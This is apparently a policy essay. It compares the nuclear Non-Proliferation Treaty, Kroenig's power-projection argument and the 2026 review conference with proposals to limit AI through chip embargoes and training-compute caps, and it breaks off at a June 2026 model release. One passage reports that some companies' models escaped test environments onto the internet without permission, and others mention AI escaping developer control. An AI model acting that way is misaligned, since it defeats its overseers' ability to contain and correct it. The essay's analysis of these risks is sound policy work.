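In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty. It forbids its members to make, possess, use or host nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. *Durable institution under fire?* attributes the treaty to the non-nuclear states' anger at how little the nuclear powers had done to disarm. Ireland and Mexico, which had led the campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s, were among its main sponsors.

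The ban treaty's supporters repeated their promise not to build nuclear weapons and demanded that the great powers make the same promise. They evidently objected more to the great powers' privilege than to their own restraint.

Kroenig's reasoning also implies that a state mainly afraid of an American invasion should be wary of a world without nuclear weapons. If every country gave up its nuclear weapons, the country with the strongest conventional forces would be freer to use them. A government that backs the ban for its own safety must therefore either think nuclear war is a greater danger than invasion or not have considered the tradeoff. Some governments may have supported the ban because it was popular at home and required no sacrifice.

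### The 2026 Review Conference

The most recent review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without agreement. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes it to a deadlock over Iran. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked consensus, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

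Negotiators had already removed much of what might have divided them. According to Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last draft no longer mentioned Iran's non-compliance, expressed concern about North Korea's programme or called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. These cuts spared both the great powers and their opponents some criticism. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found members divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

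A final document needs unanimous approval, so a single government can block it. This failure therefore reveals little about what the other governments wanted, and it is not good evidence of a revolt by small states. The loudest dispute was between the United States and Iran, whose nuclear sites American aircraft had bombed. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told AP that "rhetorical support for the NPT is strong" but that the major powers' conduct was cracking its foundations. Governments may voice such support, however, while being fairly indifferent to the treaty.

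### American pressure and inducements

Some governments joined the treaty because Washington pressed or rewarded them. Rebecca Davis Gibbons studied how it did so in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022). She expected Washington to need more effort with countries less closely tied to the American-led order. Close partners would need only ordinary diplomacy, looser ones would need material rewards or a personal appeal from the White House, and adversaries would face coercion, which would often fail. She tested this on eleven decisions about joining the treaty, extending it in 1995 and accepting the stricter inspections of the 1997 Additional Protocol.

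In *Roundtable Review 15-35*, Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) debated the book with Gibbons. The table draws on that debate for the five countries she studied.

| Country | What Washington did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Implied, with Canada, that nuclear supplies were at risk | Ratified in 1976 |
| Indonesia | Pressed it to join, then to accept the 1995 extension | Joined in 1979, resisted in 1995 |
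| Egypt | Made threats as well as requests | Joined in 1981, resisted in 1995 and refused the Additional Protocol |
| South Africa | Urged it not to back Indonesia's demands in 1995 | Supported indefinite extension |
| Cuba | Accused it of having biological weapons in 2002 | Joined in 2002 |

In 1995 Indonesia wanted the nuclear states to commit to a test ban, disarmament and security guarantees in exchange for the treaty's extension. Washington split the non-aligned states by persuading South Africa not to support these demands, and Gibbons concludes that those states received no legally binding commitments in return. Michal Onderco, who has written a history of the 1995 decision, replied that the United States would have struggled without the European Union's help, and that the treaty reflects a broader consensus. Gibbons agreed. Onderco also pointed out that she relied mostly on American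 documents, which could easily make American pressure look more decisive than it was.

Gibbons described coercion as rare in her book, but Nicholas Miller found more of it there, since a personal request from an American president can carry an implied threat. Gibbons conceded the point and suggested that Washington coerces its friends in private and its enemies in public. Outsiders seldom see private threats, so the signatures of close partners are weaker evidence of what they wanted.

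Tom Sauer, another reviewer, objected that the United States had not given nonproliferation much priority. The American arms control agency had a budget of about $35 million in 1998, compared with $7.5 billion for strategic nuclear forces. The Clinton administration abolished the agency the next year. In 1992 the political scientist Stephen Walt had told a congressman that the country would have to live with more nuclear states and would not find this "too uncomfortable or dangerous". If Sauer is right, American leaders may have cared less about their freedom of action than Gavin and Kroenig think. But the small budget could also mean that most governments needed little persuading.

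Pressure and payment show at most that a government would not have joined the Nonproliferation Treaty at that moment on the terms first offered, not that it lost by joining. In Verdier's model, the cartel rewards states that then gain from the end of a local arms race, and it pays some that would have joined without payment. Japan may have delayed ratification partly to obtain better terms for its nuclear industry, and Gibbons suspects that it would have ratified sooner if President Nixon had shown more interest.

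Gibbons accepts much of Kroenig's account of American motives. Amadae quotes her as writing that the superpowers realised that smaller states able to deter them could stop them "from acting in areas of interest around the globe". Amadae also credits her with showing that the United States bore the burden of the treaty but benefited by limiting its potential opponents' military capabilities while keeping its own nuclear posture. Amadae concludes that the wish for superior power projection drives both that posture and American insistence on the treaty. In her reply, Gibbons wrote that Washington has a greater strategic interest than many other states in stopping the spread of the bomb, which matches the power-projection argument. But she added that most states benefit from the treaty and support it. They get some assurance that others are not building weapons, and access to nuclear technology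 for farming, medicine and energy.

### Weakening American leverage

Kelso Anderson, Mark Bell and Cheyenne Tretter argued in 2023 that Washington was losing its means of persuasion because of a decline in relative American power, political polarisation at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad. Their clearest evidence comes from the nuclear reactor market. American companies had supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russian and Chinese companies together had supplied nineteen.

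A customer with other suppliers can refuse American conditions. When the United States negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium. It settled for a non-binding statement of intent because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Political polarisation also weakens the promises the United States can offer in return, because a government that gives up a weapon permanently wants a promise that will outlast the next American election.

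President Trump's bombing of Iran in 2025 and his war with it in 2026 count against Anderson, Bell and Tretter's view that Iran's missiles and regional partners had made American military action less credible. They had also noted that he backed away from escalation several times in his first term. States without the bomb evidently still had to take American threats of force seriously, even if American reactors had lost much of their appeal.

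If the rewards for membership are shrinking, continued membership is somewhat better evidence that states value the treaty for itself. Sauer has proposed that a large group of non-nuclear states leave the NPT in protest, but AP still counted 191 parties in May 2026. Inertia probably explains part of why states stay. A country without a weapons programme gains nothing by leaving and would make its neighbours suspicious.

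### States that feared intervention

Several states that feared a stronger power behaved as Kroenig's argument predicts. India refused to sign the treaty in 1968 and built a bomb with China in mind. It had already refused when the United States gave its leaders another reason to want the bomb, by sending an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal during India's 1971 war with Pakistan.

Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all joined the Nonproliferation Treaty and later pursued nuclear weapons or the means to make them, so their signatures are weak evidence of what their governments wanted. Fear of the United States was only part of the reason, since Iraq and Iran also feared each other. Still, among small states, their conduct best fits the idea that the treaty denied them something valuable.

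Cuba at first fitted the prediction too. It voted against the treaty in 1968 and stayed out for more than thirty years. In May 2002 the American official John Bolton accused it of having a biological weapons programme, while Washington was threatening Iraq over similar charges. In September Cuba announced that it would join. Gibbons thinks it feared attack, and she points out that it gave up its right to lighter inspections and held civil defence drills in the months that followed. Sauer notes that Cuba was also short of energy and had decided to explore nuclear power. Gibbons's reading fits the timing better, though neither has Cuban documents.

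If she is right, Cuba used the treaty as protection against an invasion. A state that could not build a bomb in time was safer if it could prove that it was not trying, because suspicion of a programme could provoke an attack. Kroenig's argument leaves out this benefit. The protection was unreliable, since inspectors found no weapons in Iraq and the United States invaded anyway. Other countries with reason to fear American intervention, such as Nicaragua and Panama, joined in the 1970s without any such alarm. They could not have built a bomb either, so the argument barely applies to them.

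### States under a great power's protection

If the power-projection argument is right, allies should accept nonproliferation as long as they trust their protector, and their behaviour mostly fits this. Japan, West Germany and Italy took years to ratify, and each wanted to know what it would get in return. Surveys now give a rough idea of how much their restraint depends on American protection.

Brian Blankenship surveyed 110 foreign policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries between November 2023 and March 2024, according to a University of Oslo seminar announcement. About half were serving or had served in government. He asked them to rate their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). He then presented each of them with four situations in random order and asked again.

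The average answer at the start was 1.9, and about three-quarters of respondents were opposed. The average rose to about 2.35 if the American president said he would not defend the country, or if he withdrew American troops. It rose to 2.18 if he threatened to abandon the country unless it spent more on defence, and to 2.06 if the country doubled its defence spending without American pressure. Nearly half the respondents said the American alliance was the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb.

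The experiment suggests that losing protection would make a bomb more attractive to these respondents, but that most still would not want one. Even the largest rise covers only about an eighth of the distance from strong opposition to strong support. The true effect might be smaller, since respondents had a reason to exaggerate their interest to discourage Washington from leaving. But a hypothetical question cannot reproduce the fear of a real withdrawal. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it did not include most allies outside Europe, although a similar survey of South Korean elites found comparable effects.

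International norms were among the reasons respondents mentioned most often, so the treaty probably has some influence on these governments apart from the alliance. *NATO's Nuclear Types* found in a survey of ten member countries that public opinion also varies a good deal between allies. Europeans probably do not share a single attitude to the bomb or to American protection.

The United States has had to work harder to keep some allies non-nuclear. In April 2023 it promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more frequent visits by American strategic forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build its own weapons. Anderson, Bell and Tretter describe this as the United States having to "pay more". Chevreuil (2026) reports renewed talk in Europe of "friendly proliferation", the idea that the United States might accept allies having their own nuclear weapons.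 Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, raised the idea when he worked at think tanks. In office he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" it, but observers still doubt the administration's commitment. According to CSIS's *What Allies Want*, European leaders who use the fear of abandonment to justify higher defence spending must also avoid suggesting that they no longer want American help.

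These allies gain from nonproliferation partly because it preserves the great power's ability to defend them. Their support for the treaty is therefore consistent with Kroenig's account of American interests, but it cannot show that the United States gains more than they do.

### States with little to fear

Most of the remaining small states behaved roughly in line with the argument. They joined early and gave up nothing they had wanted, and many did not bother to attend the first review conferences. Ireland and Mexico are important exceptions because they supplied much of the initiative. Neither could have invaded a new nuclear state, neither was protecting an option to intervene, and both acted before the United States had made a treaty its priority.

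Kroenig could fairly reply that small states put few resources into nonproliferation. Ireland needed a few diplomats and some patience, whereas the United States offered security guarantees and at times considered war. By that measure, the United States showed far more interest. But a rich country can put more resources into almost anything, and a poor one with no army to send has few ways besides diplomacy to show that it is afraid. Aiken's persistence is better evidence of that fear than most of the treaty signatures, since nobody had pressed or paid him to begin.

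## Applying the argument to AI: whom different limits would constrain

Most small states gave up little when they renounced nuclear weapons, because they had never wanted them. Nearly every government wants AI, for its hospitals and tax offices as well as its army, so countries denied advanced AI would give up more than most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. It is less clear whether such a rule would also favour the great powers in the way Kroenig describes. His reasoning applies to AI only if a modest AI capability can deter a stronger state, if the leading states can keep that capability from others, and if a lead in AI gives them military options worth protecting.

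### Deterrence with a modest capability

A few warheads can deter a superpower because one of them could destroy a city and nobody can be sure of stopping them all. A weak state would need a way to do comparable harm with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, discuss two candidates, though they have terrorists in mind more than governments: biological weapons designed with AI's help, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

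The threat of a cyberattack probably would not deter a great power from invading. In the earlier numerical example, invading a country was worth 8 to the great power, and a 5 per cent chance of losing 200 was enough to keep it out. Suppose the country has no bomb but can black out several of the great power's cities for a few days, a loss of 6. Even if the great power were certain of the blackouts, it would still gain 2 by invading.

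The great power can also defend itself better against a cyberattack than against a missile. With stronger models, it can find and repair many weaknesses in its own networks before the small state exploits them. It can also reasonably doubt that a cyberattack will work at all, so uncertainty is more likely to help the great power than the small state. Waltz thought that with nuclear weapons, uncertainty helped the owner of a small arsenal.

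An engineered disease could kill as many people as nuclear weapons. If AI enabled governments to make one without the scientists they would otherwise need, the pathogen would be the deterrent, and Kroenig's argument would apply almost unchanged. But a threat to release a disease that might spread back across the border is harder to believe than a threat to launch a missile, so it would probably deter only an enemy that meant to destroy the government making the threat.

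Hendrycks and colleagues describe another kind of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which a state can practise while it is behind in AI. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations among the leading AI powers. The saboteur needs hackers or missiles but not a frontier model, and the state with the most advanced project has the most to lose. However, sabotage restricts that state's freedom to build a particular AI system, not its freedom to invade other countries. Very few small states could attack an American data centre and survive the response, so this threat does little to protect them.

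### Keeping the capability from others

Frontier AI looks easier to withhold than nuclear material if one considers only how developers make it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the two supply chains. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, lists goods with both civilian and military uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Training is also hard to hide. GPT-4's training used about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2's, and Belfield expects that another such jump by 2030 would take about as much electricity as a city of a million people.

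Critics of the nuclear comparison look at what happens after training. A September 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval ran in Russian translation, argues that inspectors can track and count nuclear materials far more easily than AI components, and that private companies with strong commercial motives do most AI development. A Romanian summary of the article, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

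France could help Israel build a bomb and expect the harm to fall on Egypt. A company that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, makes it available to every government and criminal at once and cannot take it back. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who found "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the world of nuclear weapons. Kroenig's theory that states arm countries they could not invade explains little about a supplier that has no army and cannot choose its customers.

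Some of this does less to weaken the case for withholding than it seems to, because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so publication usually spreads a capability that the leaders have already passed. But Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary. Theft is another risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) covers a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos. He inferred that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak too, leaving rival teams close behind.

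Chips still matter after a model has leaked, because they are needed to run a model as well as to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents could come to rival a skilled workforce, and that a country's power would then depend on how capable its models are and how many chips it has to run them. A country with a stolen model and 1,000 chips would get roughly a thousandth of the work that a country with a million chips got from the same model. That difference would severely limit a finance ministry or a general staff, but it might hardly matter to a terrorist cell planning one attack. Chip controls are therefore better at holding back rival states than at stopping small groups, which weakens the case for them when it rests mainly on terrorism.

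### Military reach

The power-projection argument applies only if a great power has options to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could create two new levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by using a new generation of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down incoming missiles.

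Either would widen a leader's freedom of action, and a strategic monopoly would do so against the states that Kroenig worries about. If better sensors and missile defences cut the chance of retaliation in the numerical example from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the invasion would again be worth 6. A large enough lead in AI might therefore restore the great power's option to invade.

Whether AI could do this is very uncertain. Suppose a country has ten warheads and its opponent's AI has a 95 per cent chance of locating and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, at least one warhead survives about 40 per cent of the time. If the AI's chance rises to 99 per cent, at least one still survives about 10 per cent of the time, or over 80 per cent of the time if the country has 170 warheads, roughly Pakistan's number. A surviving warhead might not reach its target, but the attacker would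 need extraordinary confidence to proceed. Small arsenals, which the power-projection argument depends on, would be the first to become vulnerable.

Specialists disagree about how seriously to take the danger that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. On a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the main ways this could happen: destroying all of an adversary's weapons at once, disabling its command networks and improving missile defence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats the threat as real and links it to military planners' long-standing interest in crippling an enemy's nuclear forces. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because a demanding set of technical conditions would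 all have to hold.

If a lead in AI widens military reach, the leader has a lot to lose from the spread of frontier AI, mostly to its closest competitor. Another nuclear state with only five bombs can deter the United States from intervening militarily, but a country whose AI models are several years behind the best American ones cannot, because the leader's advantage depends on the size of that gap. So Kroenig may be right that the strongest state loses most when the technology spreads, but his reason, that even a little of it can keep a stronger army out, mostly doesn't apply to AI.

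### Other objections to the nuclear comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She reports that critics of such work object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. They also say that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organizations do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology is developing fast and unpredictably. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the difference in generality alone makes the analogy a bad basis for policy.

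Hatz replies that most of these authors do not need the two technologies to be alike, because they borrow concepts for describing how the cases differ, learn which policies would fail for AI, and show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. This is fair to scholars, who can discard the comparison where it breaks down, but less reassuring about politicians, who tend to copy whole institutions.

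The article that Minval translated also objects to the nuclear half of the comparison. It argues that people who want to copy the nuclear order overrate it, because pressure from the superpowers often restrained would-be nuclear states more than international institutions did. It adds that the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and that the nonproliferation regime could do almost nothing to stop countries determined to have the bomb.

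This criticism fits the power-projection argument well. If the nuclear regime depended on strong states that cared enough to coerce weaker ones, an AI regime would need such states too. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping others out, but the United States and China are competing for the lead in the technology they would be policing. According to Hatz, a 2025 study led by Boudreaux argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

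Fear may also be missing. The Foreign Affairs article notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Several companies have reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, but those incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governments should first learn to govern AI at home, which they consider harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

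### Limits on spread: who would go without chips

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy of deterrence for other superpowers, nonproliferation for "rogue actors", and competitiveness for the state's own economy and army. They define rogue actors as terrorist groups and "small pariah states". They compare AI chips with uranium, whose owners were able to set rules and limit the spread of the bomb.

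They suggest three ways of keeping dangerous AI from these actors. Governments would track high-end chips to prevent smuggling, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the hardware. Developers would protect the trained parameters of their best models from theft. AI companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious requests, much as firms that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens. The last two measures partly answer the objection that chip controls do little against small groups, though neither helps once a capable model's parameters are public.

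Their stated reason is that every nation has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, because a few people could use it to make a biological weapon or disable infrastructure. The case for a common interest is stronger here than it was for nuclear weapons. An epidemic that began in Boston would reach Lima, where hospitals have fewer beds to spare, so a limit that prevented it would not mainly protect the state with the largest army.

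The argument is weaker for pariah states. Whoever controls the supply of chips will presumably decide which governments are pariahs, and a government can be one because it supports terrorism or because it has quarrelled with Washington. These are also the governments that great powers are most likely to want to coerce or overthrow. Denying them AI that might help them build a weapon or protect their networks preserves the great powers' freedom of action, whatever the official reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves those who already hold the technology free to build, urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, and aims to keep the Western world at the forefront.

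Belfield would restrict a different group. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that it regulated frontier AI properly. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, this agency would check compliance and share the technology's benefits. A weak state could qualify by passing laws and accepting inspections. Access would depend on conduct, so even a government on bad terms with Washington could in principle get chips. In practice, the exporting states would have considerable influence over the agency.

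Governments that already have chips would give up very little under either plan, but their chip makers would lose sales. This gives the strongest AI powers a domestic lobby against limits on spread. When the nuclear powers promised in Article I not to hand out bombs, they had no large industry waiting to export them, so they largely lacked such a lobby except in the trade in reactors and fuel plants.

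### Limits on development: a cap on training

A treaty could also restrict the leaders. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that caps the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. He assumes that the NATO members and China sign, and that some countries with much weaker AI capabilities may stay out, though he expects the signatories to press them to join. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers could keep improving their data and algorithms.

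His main subject is how such an agreement should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, set out the particular conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. This omission matters more for AI, because a permanent cap would give up large benefits. He recommends that the agreement last for a fixed period. The signatories would create an organisation at the start, and when the period ended it would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. The signatories would then raise the cap in steps. A signatory could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

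A cap restrains only countries that could otherwise exceed it. The table uses invented numbers to show the largest training run each of four countries could carry out two years from now. The embargo stops chip exports to the middle power and the small state.

| Country | No limits | Chip embargo | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Rival | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Middle power | 10 | 4 | 10 |
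| Small state | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The embargo does not constrain the leader and widens its advantage over the middle power from 8 times to 20 times. The cap cuts the leader's largest run by three-quarters and the rival's by half but does not affect the other two countries. This reduces the leader's advantage over the middle power to 2 times.

The nuclear parallel is therefore much weaker for a cap. The closest nuclear precedent is New START, which limited the two largest arsenals, not the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that shared Kroenig's view would favour the embargo and resist the cap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reason along similar lines. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they say is why the United States, China and others are investing so much in it.

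A country leading in AI might still sign an agreement if it feared its own project. Finke assumes that the signatories regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every state, including itself. By contrast, an American warhead in its silo was much less dangerous to Americans than a Soviet one. If the leading countries come to see the most advanced AI as dangerous to whoever builds it, they have a reason unrelated to military reach to accept limits. Without that belief, it is hard to see why the country in the lead would agree.

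### Whether a freeze would lock in the lead

A cap could also protect the leading country, which is the main reason for doubting that limits on development are fairer. Finke assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of China's. If part of that lead comes from better methods, a cap on computation would not remove that part. Suppose the leader gets twice as much out of each unit of computation as its rival. Under the cap in the example, both train with 20 units, but the leader's 20 achieve as much as 40 of the rival's. The cap would stop the rival from making up the difference by buying more chips.

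Existing models raise a similar problem. If the leader had trained a system with 40 units before the cap came into force and could keep using it, nobody else would be allowed to match that system. The 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar effect. Negotiators could set the cap high enough for rivals to catch up with the largest existing model, or they could require the leader to retire it, but the leader would probably resist retiring it.

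Countries outside the agreement would face an open attempt to keep them behind. Finke imagines an outsider that has been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit, and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which would let a signatory leave in time to stay ahead. Of 86 agreements that other researchers studied, only about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less.

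Finke warns that someone could also spend heavily to keep the limits in place after AI development had become safe. A company with the best model allowed under the limits would have a motive to do so, as would a government that expected to lose the next stage of the race.

The Baruch Plan suggests how other states would respond. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz reports Boudreaux's conclusion that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. He expects rivals to find any AI proposal unfair if it locks in one nation's advantage. The Soviet Union had good reason to be suspicious, since the United States was then the only country with the bomb and the Soviet programme was three years from its first test.

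Even so, a cap would probably preserve less of a lead than a limit on spread would. In the example, counting the leader's better methods, the cap cuts the leader's advantage over the rival from 4 times to 2 times, while the embargo leaves it at 4. A freeze on present capabilities, which would stop followers from catching up, would be much closer to the nuclear treaty than a ceiling that everyone may reach. Rivals would be right to object to a freeze and to check the terms of a ceiling carefully.

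There is reason for some caution about narrowing the lead. In a model of technology races that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. However, a cap that both sides observe should also remove part of the reason to race.

### What other states fear from a leader

Patell and Guest show how too much freedom of action could endanger a great power, whereas the power-projection argument treats it as something a great power would want more of. They consider a case in which American AI promises a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get what the United States wants in every sphere and to keep that position indefinitely. Other governments might fear that Washington would use it to destroy them as independent states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". An adversary with that fear might attack first, even at the risk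 of nuclear war.

They recommend that the United States consider a strategy of restraint, in which it shows that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could. This is hard to make believable. One method is to tie the government's hands, for instance by promising publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But the reward for breaking it might be enormous. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and counted a ruined reputation as a loss of 20, it would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break it.

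An adversary might believe the current president but fear the next one, or expect that power on this scale would change whoever held it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible rather than merely unattractive. The most ambitious of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

An adversary is much easier to reassure if it is unsure whether the United States will gain the advantage. Suppose it would lose 1,000 if the United States trampled it and 60 if it fought a preventive war. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will attack unless it thinks the chance that Washington would abuse the advantage is below 6 per cent. Now suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get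 it. The combined chance is 15 per cent, so the adversary will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below 40 per cent. This is roughly why Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical than it first appears.

The fear can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. The fact that private companies build American AI does little to ease it, because foreign officials may not believe that the companies are separate from the government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the Go-playing system built by Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind as a sign of American state power.

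A limit on spread aimed at a major rival would make this fear worse, because it widens the gap while leaving the leader free to build. A limit on development would ease it, provided the rival could verify that the leader was complying. Patell and Guest mention two alternatives to restraint: deliberately keeping AI capabilities balanced, or refraining from building superintelligence. The leader would give up some freedom of action in return for a smaller risk of attack, much as the Gilpatric Committee was willing to freeze American missiles to get a freeze on Soviet ones.

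### Small states under each limit

States that fear intervention by a stronger power, including most small pariah states, would do worst under a limit on spread. Losing access to chips would do little to weaken their deterrence, since a modest AI capability would probably not keep an invader out, but it would deprive them of economic growth and the means to protect their own networks. If the leader's AI also made small arsenals easier to find, North Korea's bombs would protect it less each year. A cap on the leaders would help these governments without restricting anything they could build, although they have no part in negotiating it in Finke's scenario.

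Ukraine shows that it matters which stronger power a state fears. Russia is neither a NATO member nor China, so it might be outside the agreement that Finke describes, while Ukraine's main supporters would be inside. Russia would gain from being outside only if it came close to the cap, and it is far from that. But Russia has already broken promises to Ukraine, so the Ukrainians could reasonably ask that Russia sign before their supporters do.

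A limit on spread would generally favour a great power's allies. Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together. But an ally that could not train such models itself would depend on its protector for far more than defence, because its banks and hospitals would run on the protector's systems. Washington could then put more pressure on that ally than it put on South Korea over reactor fuel in the 1970s. A cap would remove part of the military edge that protects allies, though it would also reduce the danger of a preventive war, in which Japan or South Korea would be much nearer the fighting than California.

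AI changes the situation most for countries with no likely invader and little need for a protector. Article IV of the nuclear treaty promised them civilian technology, but that promise is harder to keep for AI because the chips that run a country's tax system can also help to train or run a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave most of these countries alone. Belfield's plan would require them to build a regulator and admit inspectors before they could buy the best chips, which would be hard for a poor government. Hatz notes that schemes run by a club of advanced states risk deepening the division between rich and poor countries, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime. She also describes a third proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which would pair restrictions on outsiders with a commitment to share the benefits of AI broadly.

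The same countries would lose nothing immediately under a cap, since none of them is near it, but it might delay new medicines and other benefits from reaching them. In return they would get some protection from dangers that do not depend on distance. Uruguay could probably ignore an Iranian bomb, but not an engineered epidemic or an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, wherever either began. If those risks are as large as Finke assumes, Uruguay has about as much at stake per person as the United States but much less influence over the terms of a cap.

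## AI policy in practice: chips, models and access

Since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy advanced chips, and in June 2026 it briefly restricted who could use two AI models. Nearly all such controls limit the technology's spread, and how much they hurt states that lack it depends on how far behind those states are.

### Who has the capability

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and companies in those two countries made all fifty top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, take these figures from an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* counts 73 leading models released by the two countries in 2024, against 13 from the rest of the world.

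The United States and Russia hold a similar share of the world's nuclear warheads, about nine-tenths, but the remaining tenth matters much more for warheads than for computing power. Seven other states hold more than 1,200 warheads, and several of them could deter a superpower. The remaining tenth of computing power is spread over more than 180 countries, none of which has a model in the top fifty.

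These countries can still run open-weight models, and Chinese companies now make the best ones. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just announced. In one test, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours.

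| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that gave the model full control (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed (of 10) | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was still well ahead of earlier open-weight models, scoring 32 per cent overall on the V8 test compared with 24 per cent for the previous best. The evaluators also ran the American closed models with safeguards switched off, so a foreign government that rented one would get weaker performance than the table shows.

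The lag can also be roughly converted into time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in a little over two years (about 3.3 halvings), though the leader would have advanced by then.

### The June 2026 directive

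The American developer Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations to help them defend computer networks. Claude Fable 5, released for general use, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards against its use for hacking.

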